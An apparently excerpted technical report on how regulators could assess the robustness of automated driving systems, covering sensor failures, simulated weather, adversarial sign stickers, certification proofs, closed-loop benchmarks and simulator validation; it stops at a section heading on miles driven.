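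Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, trained lidar-camera detectors on clean data only, then tested them with some sensor data removed. BEVFusion, the detector they started from, scored 68.5 with all 32 lidar beams, 56.9 with 16, 47.3 with 4 and 11.3 with 1. With one beam, its six cameras still worked perfectly, yet it scored far below BEVFormer, a camera-only detector that scores 41.7 on undamaged scenes from the same dataset. BEVFusion had apparently come to depend so heavily on its lidar that it couldn't work from its cameras alone. Ding and colleagues' redesigned version scored 22.8 with one beam. Two kinds of sensor therefore provide redundancy only if the software can still work when either one fails.

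Bad weather also tends to affect the lidar and cameras at once. Heavy simulated snow lowered BEVFusion's score by 3.7 points when it affected only the lidar, 5.5 when it affected only the cameras, and 12.1 when it affected both, which is more than the two separate losses combined. Fog and motion blur produced the same pattern, so a maker who corrupts the data from one sensor at a time will underestimate the effect of a snowstorm.

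### From severity levels to real weather

An authority would struggle to turn most of these results into a limit on where a car may drive. The severity levels behind the table don't correspond to physical quantities such as snowfall or visibility, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of corrupted clips from forward-facing car cameras, sets its five levels at 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on its own scale. An authority can't tell from these levels whether a car should stop driving at 10 or 30 millimetres of rain an hour. Some benchmarks don't even use a fixed scale. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) compares each detector's resistance with that of a baseline detector, which is useful for researchers but unsuitable as a pass mark, because a detector can beat a poor baseline and still be dangerous.

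Fog is easier to describe in physical terms. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) add fog to photographs so that the share of light reaching the camera from *d* metres away is exp(−0.06*sd*), where *s* is the fog's strength, from 0 to 1. At full strength, about 5% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera.

They used such edits to find out where a detector stops being good enough. They set a fixed minimum of 0.65 for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, and tested three detectors on 4,201 mixtures of fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. YOLO11s, the best of the three in clean conditions, met the minimum in 3,007 mixtures, Faster R-CNN in 2,266 and RT-DETR in 489. But in half-strength fog and the lowest light, only YOLO11s fell below the minimum, so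 the best detector in clean conditions isn't the best choice in all conditions.

A map like this is close to what a maker needs to define an operational design domain (ODD). A program can keep the number of tests low by choosing each new test where the outcome is most uncertain. For combinations of three weather factors, this took about 69 tests on average instead of 729. The maps don't transfer well, though. When Li and colleagues used one detector's map for another, it was wrong in 34.5% of cases. For a new view on a familiar route, their predictions were right for 78% of weather settings, and for 82% after four tests at that spot.

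All of these results depend on how closely simulated weather resembles real weather. The evidence is fairly encouraging for comparisons between models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between models' average scores on simulated corruptions and on real recordings of bad conditions, and concluded that simulation is a reliable proxy. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) cautions that simulation and reality can agree strongly on average but still differ for particular corruptions. A correlation also shows only that models that do well in simulation tend to do well in reality, not that they lose the same number of points in both, which an authority with a fixed minimum score needs to know. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset with three calibrated fog densities, advises users to check any result against real measurements.

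In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Relative performance fell most at night, by 50% to 63%, compared with 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog.

The fog result is less reassuring than it looks, because the overall score gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, and the foggy recordings contained only 23 buses. All five detectors happened to do better on those buses than on buses in clear weather, which raised the overall score. For people, the score fell by 9% to 13%. The clear and foggy scenes also came from different datasets, so the comparison mixes the effect of fog with the effects of different streets and cameras.

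The same study includes a real example of the problem shown earlier with the invented detectors B and C. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score, the largest share of the five, while YOLO11m kept 75%. Yet YOLO11m still scored higher in bad conditions, averaging 50.9 against 45.0 for Faster R-CNN.

### Searching for the worst case

To test a model against attacks, an examiner has to search for its weaknesses as an attacker would. The examiner first limits how much an image may change, such as by allowing each colour value to move by at most two steps on the 0–255 scale, or by allowing only ten pixels to change. A program then searches within that limit for the change that does the most damage. If the program has access to the model's internal parameters, it can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker pushes the model towards a wrong answer, adjust the image,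 and repeat the process.

A search that finds a failure proves that the network can fail within the limit, but finding no failure proves little, since a better search might have found one.

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) turned such searches into an early test procedure of the kind an authority could use. The procedure, developed with Germany's information security agency, starts with a trained network, a set of test images and a list of permitted changes, such as rotation by up to 15 degrees. For each image that the network classifies correctly, a program searches for a permitted change that makes the network misclassify it. The robustness score is the share of these images for which the program finds none. Developers then study the failures, which may cluster in conditions such as direct sunlight. They improve the training data, add more demanding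 changes to the list and test again.

The researchers tried this on two networks that recognise German traffic signs, with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. Both scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. But when the program could alter every pixel slightly and separately, the less accurate network gave a stable answer for about half the images, and the more accurate one for practically none. Scores were also very low for stickers placed on the signs. These results illustrate a warning in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) that evidence about one type of change doesn't establish robustness to another.

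Combinations of changes were harder too. The score was 94.7% when the program could only shift the image and 93.0% when it could only rescale it, but 85.5% when it could do both. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated and combining them did no extra harm, the score would have been about 88%.

The procedure is a sensible compromise between the worst-case and average readings of robustness. It requires a correct answer under every permitted change the program tries, but averages the results over the images. An authority would still have to read the score together with the network's accuracy, and the procedure has no pass mark. Berghoff and colleagues wanted concrete test criteria and an obligation to meet them. The vehicle approval rules still contain neither for perception.

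### Stickers on production cars

An attacker needs access to the car's data to change individual pixels. A physical attack has to work through the camera as distance, angle and lighting change. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists many physical attacks that researchers have tried on traffic-sign recognition, including stickers, projected light, lasers and shadows.

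Most of these experiments used researchers' own networks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four production car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The attacks were meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the cars, using patterns computed on publicly available networks. According to the original papers, such patterns fooled a network they weren't designed for about 52% of the time on average. On the production cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and car had no effect, while the other two worked reliably.

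One likely reason is that these cars store each sign they recognise until they have passed its position, which makes real signs harder to hide but fake ones easier to introduce. To hide a stop sign, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time, independently at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A fake sign has to be recognised only once, so one that works just 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The real figures are probably less extreme, because consecutive images look alike and the attempts are therefore not independent.

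The trial covered sign recognition for driver assistance, not an automated driving system (ADS), and the researchers couldn't inspect the cars' software. An attacker who obtained the software might do better. However, Wang and colleagues calculate that even with full access to the network, the success rate of some hiding attacks drops to 6.6% or less once they account for the car's memory. An authority would learn most by searching for weaknesses with full access to the network, then testing whether those weaknesses matter in the complete car.

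### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every input within a set limit, including those that no attacker or examiner has thought of. One method follows the whole set of permitted images through the network's calculations and shows that none produces a different answer. In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues wrote that such methods couldn't handle the large networks used in practice. Most covered only small changes to pixel values, and even robustness to image rotation was difficult to verify.

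Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size because it doesn't require anyone to analyse the network's interior. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *pA* be the probability of the most common answer, say "stop sign", and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. The most common answer then stays the same for every change to the original image that is shorter than

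*R* = (*s*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula holds because a change of length *d* shifts all the noisy copies by *d*/*s* standard deviations. For any network, this shift can lower Φ⁻¹(*pA*) and raise Φ⁻¹(*pB*) by at most *d*/*s* each. The runner-up can therefore become as probable as the top class only when *d* reaches *R*.

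With *s* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.99 and *pB* = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16, which is very small. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by one grey level in 255, which nobody would notice, changes 150,528 values by 1/255 each. The length of this change is √150,528/255, or about 1.52, so it falls outside the guarantee. So does turning a single black pixel white, which has a length of √3, or about 1.73. A sticker that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each value by half the scale is much further outside, with a length of about 17. The network may well give the right answer in all these cases, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

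The radius is hard to enlarge. Doubling the noise doubles *R* only if the network still recognises the sign as often through the heavier noise. The number of copies also limits the radius an examiner can prove, because *pA* has to be estimated from them. Even if all of 100,000 copies give the same answer, an examiner who wants 99.9% confidence can conclude only that *pA* is at least about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when *s* = 0.5.

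For a regulator, such a proof has other limits. It shows that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so a network that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a billboard can have a large radius. Each proof covers one image, so proofs for 10,000 test images don't extend to the next image the car records. The proof also applies only to the version of the network that takes a vote over noisy copies. A car that used 1,000 copies of each image, at 30 images a second, would have to run the network 30,000 times a second for each camera. The formula is for networks that give one answer per image, but a detector reports a list of objects with positions, so someone would first have to define what counts as the same answer.

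The main difficulty is that distance between pixel values has little to do with weather or vandalism. A proof of this kind can rule out certain very small digital attacks, but it is almost no help in deciding whether a car may drive in the rain. Such a proof would be more useful for a small network whose inputs are physical quantities. For example, a network might decide whether to brake from a few distances and speeds. If an engineer could prove that its decision doesn't change when a distance is wrong by half a metre, they would know how accurate the sensor has to be.

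Proving anything about a large network still takes a lot of computing power. Owotogbe and colleagues list verification among the kinds of robustness assessment whose computing demands can limit how much testing is possible. Some newer work aims for a guarantee about the error rate, which is weaker but more relevant. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* investigates setting a separate confidence threshold for each type of weather to keep the expected share of missed objects below a chosen limit, with a stated increase in false alarms.

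In a common form of this guarantee, engineers measure the average share *m* of objects missed in *n* labelled images and choose a threshold for which (*nm* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the limit. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image. Real data for bad weather are scarce, and one established fog dataset has only 101 images. With that many, a limit of 5% requires a measured rate of about 4.1% or less, and with 19 images it would require a rate of zero.

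A bound on missed objects in fog is much more relevant to an authority than a bound on pixel distance. But it holds only if the fog on the road resembles the fog in the sample. It also applies only to the average, so a detector could meet it and still miss the same kind of pedestrian every time.

### Whether better detection means safer driving

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 lidar detectors, one at a time, in the same simulated car on 36 routes in dense traffic. Detectors with higher average precision had fewer collisions, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The correlation rose to 0.96 when the score gave more weight to objects close to the car. Computing the detection scores took about four minutes, while driving all the routes took three days per detector.

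The set-up probably strengthened the correlation. Eight of the detectors were half-trained versions of the other eight, which widened the range of quality. A score that separates good detectors from half-trained ones may be less useful for choosing between two good ones. The simulator also supplied lane and traffic-light information directly to the car, and every test used the same planner, a limitation that Schreier and colleagues acknowledge.

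Some researchers want to replace ordinary detection scores with measures of danger. *LSM* (2024), on lane detection, describes unsafe situations where the usual scores are excellent, and one situation where they are low but the new measure gives a rating of safe. *EPSM* (2025) combines lane and object detection in a single safety score, but says this can't guarantee a safe vehicle. A measure that seems closer to driving doesn't necessarily predict it better, though the argument for using one is plausible. Schreier and colleagues also tested a measure of how far detection errors shift the planner's path, and its correlation with collisions was only 0.77, well below that of plain average precision.

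A more serious problem with detection scores is that a system can detect a vehicle and still hit it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end systems in simulated emergencies, such as an oncoming vehicle in the car's path. The collision rate was 37.5% for DiffusionDrive and 28.0% for SparseDrive. In about 96% of the collisions, the system had detected the other vehicle. For DiffusionDrive, a vehicle counted as detected if the system found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so some of these detections may have come late.

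Detection helped DiffusionDrive in the head-on scenarios, but it still crashed in 56% of the cases in which it detected the other vehicle, compared with 79% of those in which it missed it. Across all scenarios combined, it crashed more often when it detected the other vehicle (30% of cases) than when it missed it (17%), because most of the vehicles it missed were stationary and it hit none of those.

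Seyam and colleagues then retrained only the planning part of each system, using 50 dangerous scenes generated for that system. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 19.2% and SparseDrive's to 12.2%. Because perception had not changed, a perception test on the same images would have given identical results before and after retraining, although both systems now crashed about half as often.

The two experiments are compatible because one changed the detector and kept the planner, while the other did the reverse. A detection score can help a regulator judge whether a new version of a detector is likely to make a given car safer, if the rest of the software stays the same. It is a poor basis for comparing cars with different planners or deciding whether a car is safe enough.

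## Testing the whole driving system in simulation

Perception tests can't show whether a car will crash, because that also depends on the planner and on the consequences of each decision. To find out, an examiner has to let the software drive. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it encounters next. If it brakes late, for example, the next camera image shows the vehicle ahead closer. In an open-loop test, the system plans a path for a recorded scene, which stays the same whatever the system plans, and a program compares the plan with what the human driver and the other road users did.

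Open-loop tests need few resources and isolate causes well. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) added simulated dirt to the camera images of recorded scenes with a road user in the car's path. They tested vision-language-action models, which are driving networks built on models trained with images and text. With clean images, 16.1% of the plans from one such model, AutoVLA, led to a collision. The rate rose to 20.9% when the dirt hid the road user, but only to 16.9% when the same amount of dirt lay elsewhere. A test that ignores where the dirt falls would combine these two results.

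These percentages aren't crash rates, though. In the collisions with clean images, the planned path first touched the other road user after a median of 4.5 seconds, and a real car would have replanned several times by then. Only a closed-loop test can show whether it would have detected the danger in time. To avoid injuries, such tests mostly take place in simulators.

### The driving score

Most closed-loop tests in research use CARLA, a free driving simulator, and its driving score. For each route, the score is

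*D* = *R* × *P*,

where *R* is the percentage of the route that the car completes and *P* is a penalty factor. *P* starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1 that depends on the type of infraction. As *BLUE* (2026) points out, one serious infraction can therefore lower the score substantially.

Suppose that hitting a vehicle multiplies *P* by 0.6 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs two red lights scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7² ≈ 23.5. With the same invented penalties, a car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle scores 60, and so does a car that stops safely after 60% of the route, even though an authority would much prefer the car that stops.

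The score also depends heavily on the length of the route. If a car always reaches its destination but hits vehicles at random, on average once per kilometre, its average score is 100 × e^(−0.4*k*), where *k* is the expected number of collisions on the route. The average is 94 on 150-metre routes and less than 2 on 10-kilometre routes, although the collision rate is the same. A driving score of 90 therefore means little without a description of the routes.

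### S-RAF and the trouble with ratios

An early attempt to turn the driving score into a measure of robustness came from Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024), in *S-RAF*. They call a driving agent robust if it sustains its performance under disturbances without collisions or traffic violations. Their framework first runs the agent on a route without disturbances, then repeats the route under several kinds of disturbance:

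- Something covers part of the camera's or lidar's view, or the weather turns bad.
- A sensor develops a fault, such as black and white specks in the camera image, missing lidar beams, or random errors in the satellite positioning, motion sensor or speedometer.
- Other road users behave in ways the agent didn't meet in training, for instance in a chaotic street scene.

Each kind of disturbance can have several versions, such as three types of weather, and the framework keeps only the lowest driving score for each kind. It divides this score by the undisturbed score to get a robustness ratio. It ranks the agents by their "robustness driving score", which is the average of the lowest scores, not of the ratios.

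Omeiza and colleagues tested three research agents that had done well in CARLA competitions between 2020 and 2022. The table compares two of them, LBC and InterFuser, under the seven kinds of disturbance that both faced. Each disturbed score is the published ratio multiplied by the corresponding undisturbed score.

| Condition | LBC: share kept | LBC: score | InterFuser: share kept | InterFuser: score |
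|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | – | 12.5 | – | 54.4 |
| Covered camera | 24% | 3.0 | 93% | 50.7 |
| Bad weather | 22% | 2.7 | 24% | 13.0 |
| Unfamiliar traffic | 100% | 12.5 | 100% | 54.3 |
| Camera noise | 47% | 5.9 | 24% | 13.0 |
| Positioning noise | 100% | 12.5 | 55% | 29.7 |
| Motion sensor noise | 69% | 8.7 | 100% | 54.3 |
| Speedometer noise | 100% | 12.5 | 67% | 36.3 |
| Mean of the seven | 66% | 8.3 | 66% | 35.9 |

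The two agents are equally robust by the average ratio, since each keeps about 66% of its score. But LBC completed only 28% of each disturbed route on average, compared with 52% for InterFuser. Under camera noise, LBC keeps twice as large a share of its score as InterFuser but still scores less than half as much. LBC's ratios may be good partly because it usually gets stuck early, so a faulty speedometer hardly lowers its already low score. Omeiza and colleagues warn that LBC doesn't seem safe despite its good ratios.

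This is the same problem as with the invented detector C, and the remedy is again a fixed floor. With a floor of 30, InterFuser would pass under four of the seven disturbances and LBC under none. The ratio is still useful alongside the floor, because it shows that bad weather cuts InterFuser's score by three-quarters. But an authority would have trouble justifying 30 or any other driving score as a floor, because the score doesn't correspond to a level of harm. It could more easily defend a floor such as "no collision with a pedestrian in any run".

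Averaging over the disturbances can also hide an agent's near-total failure under one of them. The third agent, NEAT, kept only 0.1% of its score when its camera image was noisy. It still ranked above LBC, with a robustness driving score of 12.3 against 8.3, because it did better under most of the other disturbances. An authority should therefore apply its floor to each disturbance separately.

Taking the worst run is sensible for safety, but the result depends on the number of runs. Because scores vary by chance, the lowest of ten tends to be lower than the lowest of three, even if the disturbance has no effect. An examiner should therefore run the undisturbed route the same number of times and compare the lowest scores.

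The figures come from one route, three research agents and one simulator, so they illustrate the method and say little about cars on sale.

### Newer benchmarks

*Bench2Drive*, now the most common closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end systems, has 220 routes covering 44 types of situation, such as another car cutting in. Each route is only about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) compares the benchmark to a training exercise, because the models have already driven in the same simulated towns during training.

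Driving scores on Bench2Drive have risen quickly. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which adds a layer of software around an existing driving model, reached 97.7 in November 2026, slightly above the 97.0 of a rule-based program that reads the true positions of all objects directly from the simulator. The driving score therefore barely distinguishes the best systems now.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a harder test made of 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something that CARLA's standard situations don't, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Because nothing else differs, that change explains most of any systematic drop in performance. The table shows the share of routes that each model completed successfully.

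| Model | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (vision-language) | 52.0% | 46.0% | 12% |
| TCP (camera) | 39.1% | 31.4% | 20% |
| HiP-AD (cameras) | 70.7% | 56.7% | 20% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
| UniAD (cameras) | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24% |
| SimLingo (vision-language) | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
| PlanT 2.0 (true object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |
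| Rule-based expert (true object positions) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 2% |

The seven learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. Orion lost the least but completed fewer of the changed routes than four of the others, so the ratio is misleading here too. The expert's result shows that a car can complete nearly all of the changed routes. Without it, a low score might only mean that the situations were impossible.

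The individual failures are more informative than the averages. In one situation, a wall blocks the road, usually printed with a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest learned models fell from nearly perfect results to zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 drove around roadworks perfectly until Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, and then it failed every time. The model was given the exact position of every object, so better perception wouldn't have helped. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane.

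Gerstenecker and colleagues use the word "robustness" for only one group of situations in their benchmark, where the added objects should not affect how the car drives, such as cones in a neighbouring lane. The models did best in this group. They did worst when they had to do something unfamiliar, such as wait in front of a fully blocked road or follow people walking in the lane. SimLingo, one of the models, hit those pedestrians in 87% of cases. A maker could therefore truthfully report a good "robustness" result from this benchmark even if its car hit pedestrians in the lane.

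*ROSE-Drive* has since raised the success rate of another model, AutoMoT, on Fail2Drive from 64% to 89%. Its developers extended the system for the benchmark's unusual situations, so the increase doesn't show how it would handle situations it wasn't prepared for. The improvement in AutoMoT's driving score from 79.5 to 91.8 on routes held back from development is better evidence.

There is less closed-loop evidence for vision-language models. *Bench2ADVLM* (2025) found that the models available in 2025 still had limited performance when their decisions affected what they faced next. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) tests newer models with image corruptions, some seen in training and some not, but the traffic in these tests doesn't react to the vehicle. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four general-purpose models, none designed for driving, steered a real Toyota Corolla on a short course. GPT-6 Astra finished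 on its second attempt, and none of the others got halfway. These models are very different from a purpose-built automated driving system (ADS), so their failures provide little evidence about robotaxis.

#### Delay

A closed-loop test can also show how slow computing affects driving, which a test on single images can't. The car keeps moving while the software processes an image, and at 50 km/h it travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. When *SWIFT* (2026) delayed a system's commands on Bench2Drive, the system's driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds to 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000.

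*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a much steeper drop. Its models completed at least 92% of their routes with an added delay of up to 100 milliseconds, but at most 8% with 200. An examiner who stopped testing at 100 milliseconds would have had little warning of this drop. Unlike a car's stopping distance, the performance of these systems doesn't change smoothly enough for an engineer to predict the result at one delay from the results at two others, and a delay that is safe for one system may be disastrous for another.

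#### Flaws in the test itself

A benchmark's own software can distort its results. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often overrides a model's steering and steers toward the next point on the route instead, in some situations in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of UniAD, an end-to-end system, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of VAD, another end-to-end system, stayed at about 52. They also tested a program that ignores every sensor and follows the route at a constant 18 km/h. It scored 48.6, nearly as much as UniAD and VAD under the standard set-up.

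The benchmark's comfort score was also flawed. It counts the share of one-second intervals without harsh movements, so a car that gets stuck scores well. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent stationary. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured comfort per metre driven instead, the correlation dropped to 0.06.

Researchers had used the benchmark widely before anyone reported these faults. A maker's private simulator has far fewer outside users who might find similar faults. An authority should therefore examine the controller and the scoring program as well as the results, and ask how a car that ignores its sensors would score on the same test.

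### From a sentence to a test case

Benchmarks contain the situations their designers thought of. Approval requires choosing situations more systematically. Engineers commonly describe them at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario adds the quantities that can vary and their ranges. In this example, the car's speed might range from 20 to 50 km/h, its distance from the pedestrian from 5 to 40 metres, and its braking from 5 m/s² on a wet road to 8 m/s² on a dry one. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example 50 km/h, 20 metres and a dry road, so that a simulator can run it.

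This structure lets an examiner say how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests cover, though there are several ways to measure coverage. The most obvious is to divide each quantity's range into steps and test every combination. Five quantities with ten steps each require 100,000 tests, and each additional ten-step quantity multiplies that number by ten.

Testing every pair of values at least once takes fewer than 200 tests, because each test covers ten pairs. These tests would catch a car that fails whenever it is dark and wet, but could easily miss one that fails only when it is dark and wet and the pedestrian is a child.

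An examiner can also weight each combination by how often it occurs on the road. Suppose the tested combinations account for 99.9% of driving within the ODD. The fleet of 3,000 cars from the earlier example drives about 11 million hours a year, so it would still spend about 11,000 of those hours in untested combinations.

All three figures measure coverage of a list, and the list may be incomplete. If it doesn't vary the orientation of other vehicles, for example, it leaves out the truck lying on its side. The boundaries of the ODD also limit what the tests can show. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, makes recommendations for PRISSMA, a French research project on approving AI in automated transport that ran from 2021 to 2024. Its example of an ODD, for a trial in Paris, excludes roundabouts and U-turns and notes that the test track had none. Tests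 could cover that ODD completely without showing how the vehicle handles roundabouts.

That is acceptable for a trial, but a maker shouldn't set the limits of a commercial service to suit its test facilities. The PRISSMA recommendations also say an approval should specify how it divides the checking among audits, simulation, closed sites and open roads, and justify every requirement it leaves out. An authority could apply the same rule to situations by having the maker justify each one it excludes.

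### Searching for rare failures

If a car fails in one in every million situations, an examiner who picks situations at random needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 20 seconds per test, that would take one computer almost two years. Examiners therefore use several methods to find failures faster.

One method is to look for the border between success and failure. The ADS in the earlier example takes 0.8 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, so at 50 km/h it needs 23.2 metres to stop. An examiner who doesn't know this can start by placing a simulated pedestrian 22.5 metres ahead, halfway between 5 and 40 metres. The car hits her, so the next test is halfway between 22.5 and 40 metres, and each later test halves the remaining range again. Nine tests locate the border to within 10 centimetres, while testing every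 10 centimetres would take about 350. But this method works only if there is a single border. A learned system might stop for a pedestrian at 25 metres, fail to detect her at 28 because of the lighting, and stop again at 30.

Régnier and colleagues cover both border analysis and metamorphic testing, which checks how behaviour changes between related situations. For instance, the car should drive the same way if the parked van is blue instead of white. The examiner doesn't need to know the ideal path in either case, because any large difference is suspicious. Fail2Drive uses irrelevant objects in the same way. PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around a mailbox that wasn't in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a traffic cone would stand at roadworks.

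A more aggressive method searches for the car's weaknesses by making the surrounding traffic behave in ways designed to cause trouble. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), UniAD and VAD scored notably lower in such traffic than in steady traffic. This search may produce crashes that no driver could avoid, so the examiner also needs a check like the expert program in Fail2Drive to remove them.

These searches show that a failure exists but not how often it would happen. To estimate that, the examiner must correct for having deliberately chosen dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out within 10 metres of the car once in every 100,000 times it passes a parked van. The examiner simulates 1,000 such cases at various speeds, and the car hits the pedestrian in 400 of them. The estimated rate of these collisions is 0.4 in 100,000, or four in a million passes. Random testing would have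 needed 250,000 passes, on average, to produce one such collision.

The simulator provides only the 0.4, the probability of a collision once a pedestrian steps out. How often pedestrians step out has to be measured on real streets, and if they do so ten times as often as assumed, the collision rate is also ten times as high. A search in simulation can therefore support a worst-case claim about robustness by itself, but a claim about the average case also needs traffic data.

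### Checking the simulator against real driving

These results are worth little if the simulator is wrong, so the EU and UN rules require makers to show that their simulator is credible. The check is simple in principle. The maker runs the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and on a track, then compares the results. It can compare individual measurements, such as the braking distance on a wet road or the number of lidar points returned from a dummy, as well as the outcome of the whole drive. The individual measurements matter because two errors can cancel out in the outcome of one scenario and add up in another.

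A simulator can agree with track tests in most scenarios and still miss many of the real failures. Suppose a maker runs 100 scenarios both in the simulator and on the track. The car passes 92 in both, fails 3 in both, fails 2 only in the simulator and fails 3 only on the track. The two methods agree in 95% of scenarios, but the simulator misses half of the six real failures. An authority should therefore look at agreement on failures separately, and to demonstrate that agreement, a maker needs enough scenarios in which the car actually fails.

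Published measurements of the gap between simulation and reality are scarce, and one of the clearest comes from a model car. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) compares a miniature vehicle with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the vehicle and its track. With a realistic camera delay, the simulated vehicle strayed from its path by about 2.4 centimetres on average. In four physical runs, the error was 3.9 to 6.5 centimetres, or 1.6 to 2.7 times as much. The twin delayed only the camera images, not the commands to the vehicle, which may explain part of the difference. These ratios can't be assumed to hold for a full-size car, but they show that a simulator can be good enough for developing a system and still underestimate error too much to set a safety margin.

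Other road users are probably harder to simulate than the car itself. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses 800 recorded traffic situations in digital copies of 15 real intersections. The traffic is realistic because real people produced it, but it can't react to the tested car. If that car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated road users that react avoid this problem, but then someone has to show that they react as people would.

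Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in reality, and they don't claim that their results transfer to real roads. Calling it necessary seems too strong. A system trained only on real images might fail in CARLA because the graphics differ from its training data, and still drive well on real roads. A failure in the simulator is a reason to investigate, and it becomes evidence against the car once the examiner has reproduced it on a track or ruled out the simulator as the cause.

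Examiners can also bring part of the simulation into a real car. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) first applied 72 kinds of camera and lidar perturbation to recordings. Their computers could produce some of these fast enough for live use, and they added those to the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. They tested two systems, an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system that uses lidar.

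Results on the recordings poorly predicted results in the drives. On the recordings, simulated raindrops on the lens caused an average steering error of 0.80, compared with 0.23 for an effect like looking through frosted glass. On the street, the car completed the route with the strongest raindrops, but with the frosted glass it steered too far and failed at the three highest strengths. In the lidar tests, the car finished when random thinning of the data left only 74% of the original detections, but it failed at every strength of scattered false points, which left 96%. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles sometimes vanished for a few frames during the drives and then reappeared, which may have disrupted planning even though the average detection rate was high.

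This experiment compares recordings with real driving, so it doesn't show how well a closed-loop simulator would have predicted the failures. It also included only 119 drives across dozens of perturbations, so many of the results probably depend on a single run. But the contradictions are too large and frequent for chance alone to explain.

The experiment also showed that the most physically detailed weather models were too slow to use in a moving car. One snow model needed about 36 seconds for each lidar scan, when the limit was 0.2 seconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced such models with simpler approximations, which require separate evidence that they are realistic. There is some evidence for those used with the camera system. After the team retrained the system on artificially altered images, it coped better with real rain, glare and dirt on the windscreen, and drove as well as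 before in normal conditions.

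## What crash records and miles driven can show

Makers also offer regulators the record of their cars on public roads, where the weather and the other road users are real. By late 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles without a driver, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on similar streets. This is strong evidence that the cars are safe on average where they drive, but much weaker evidence of robustness, because an average over mostly ordinary miles can hide very bad driving in rare conditions.

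### How many miles without a death

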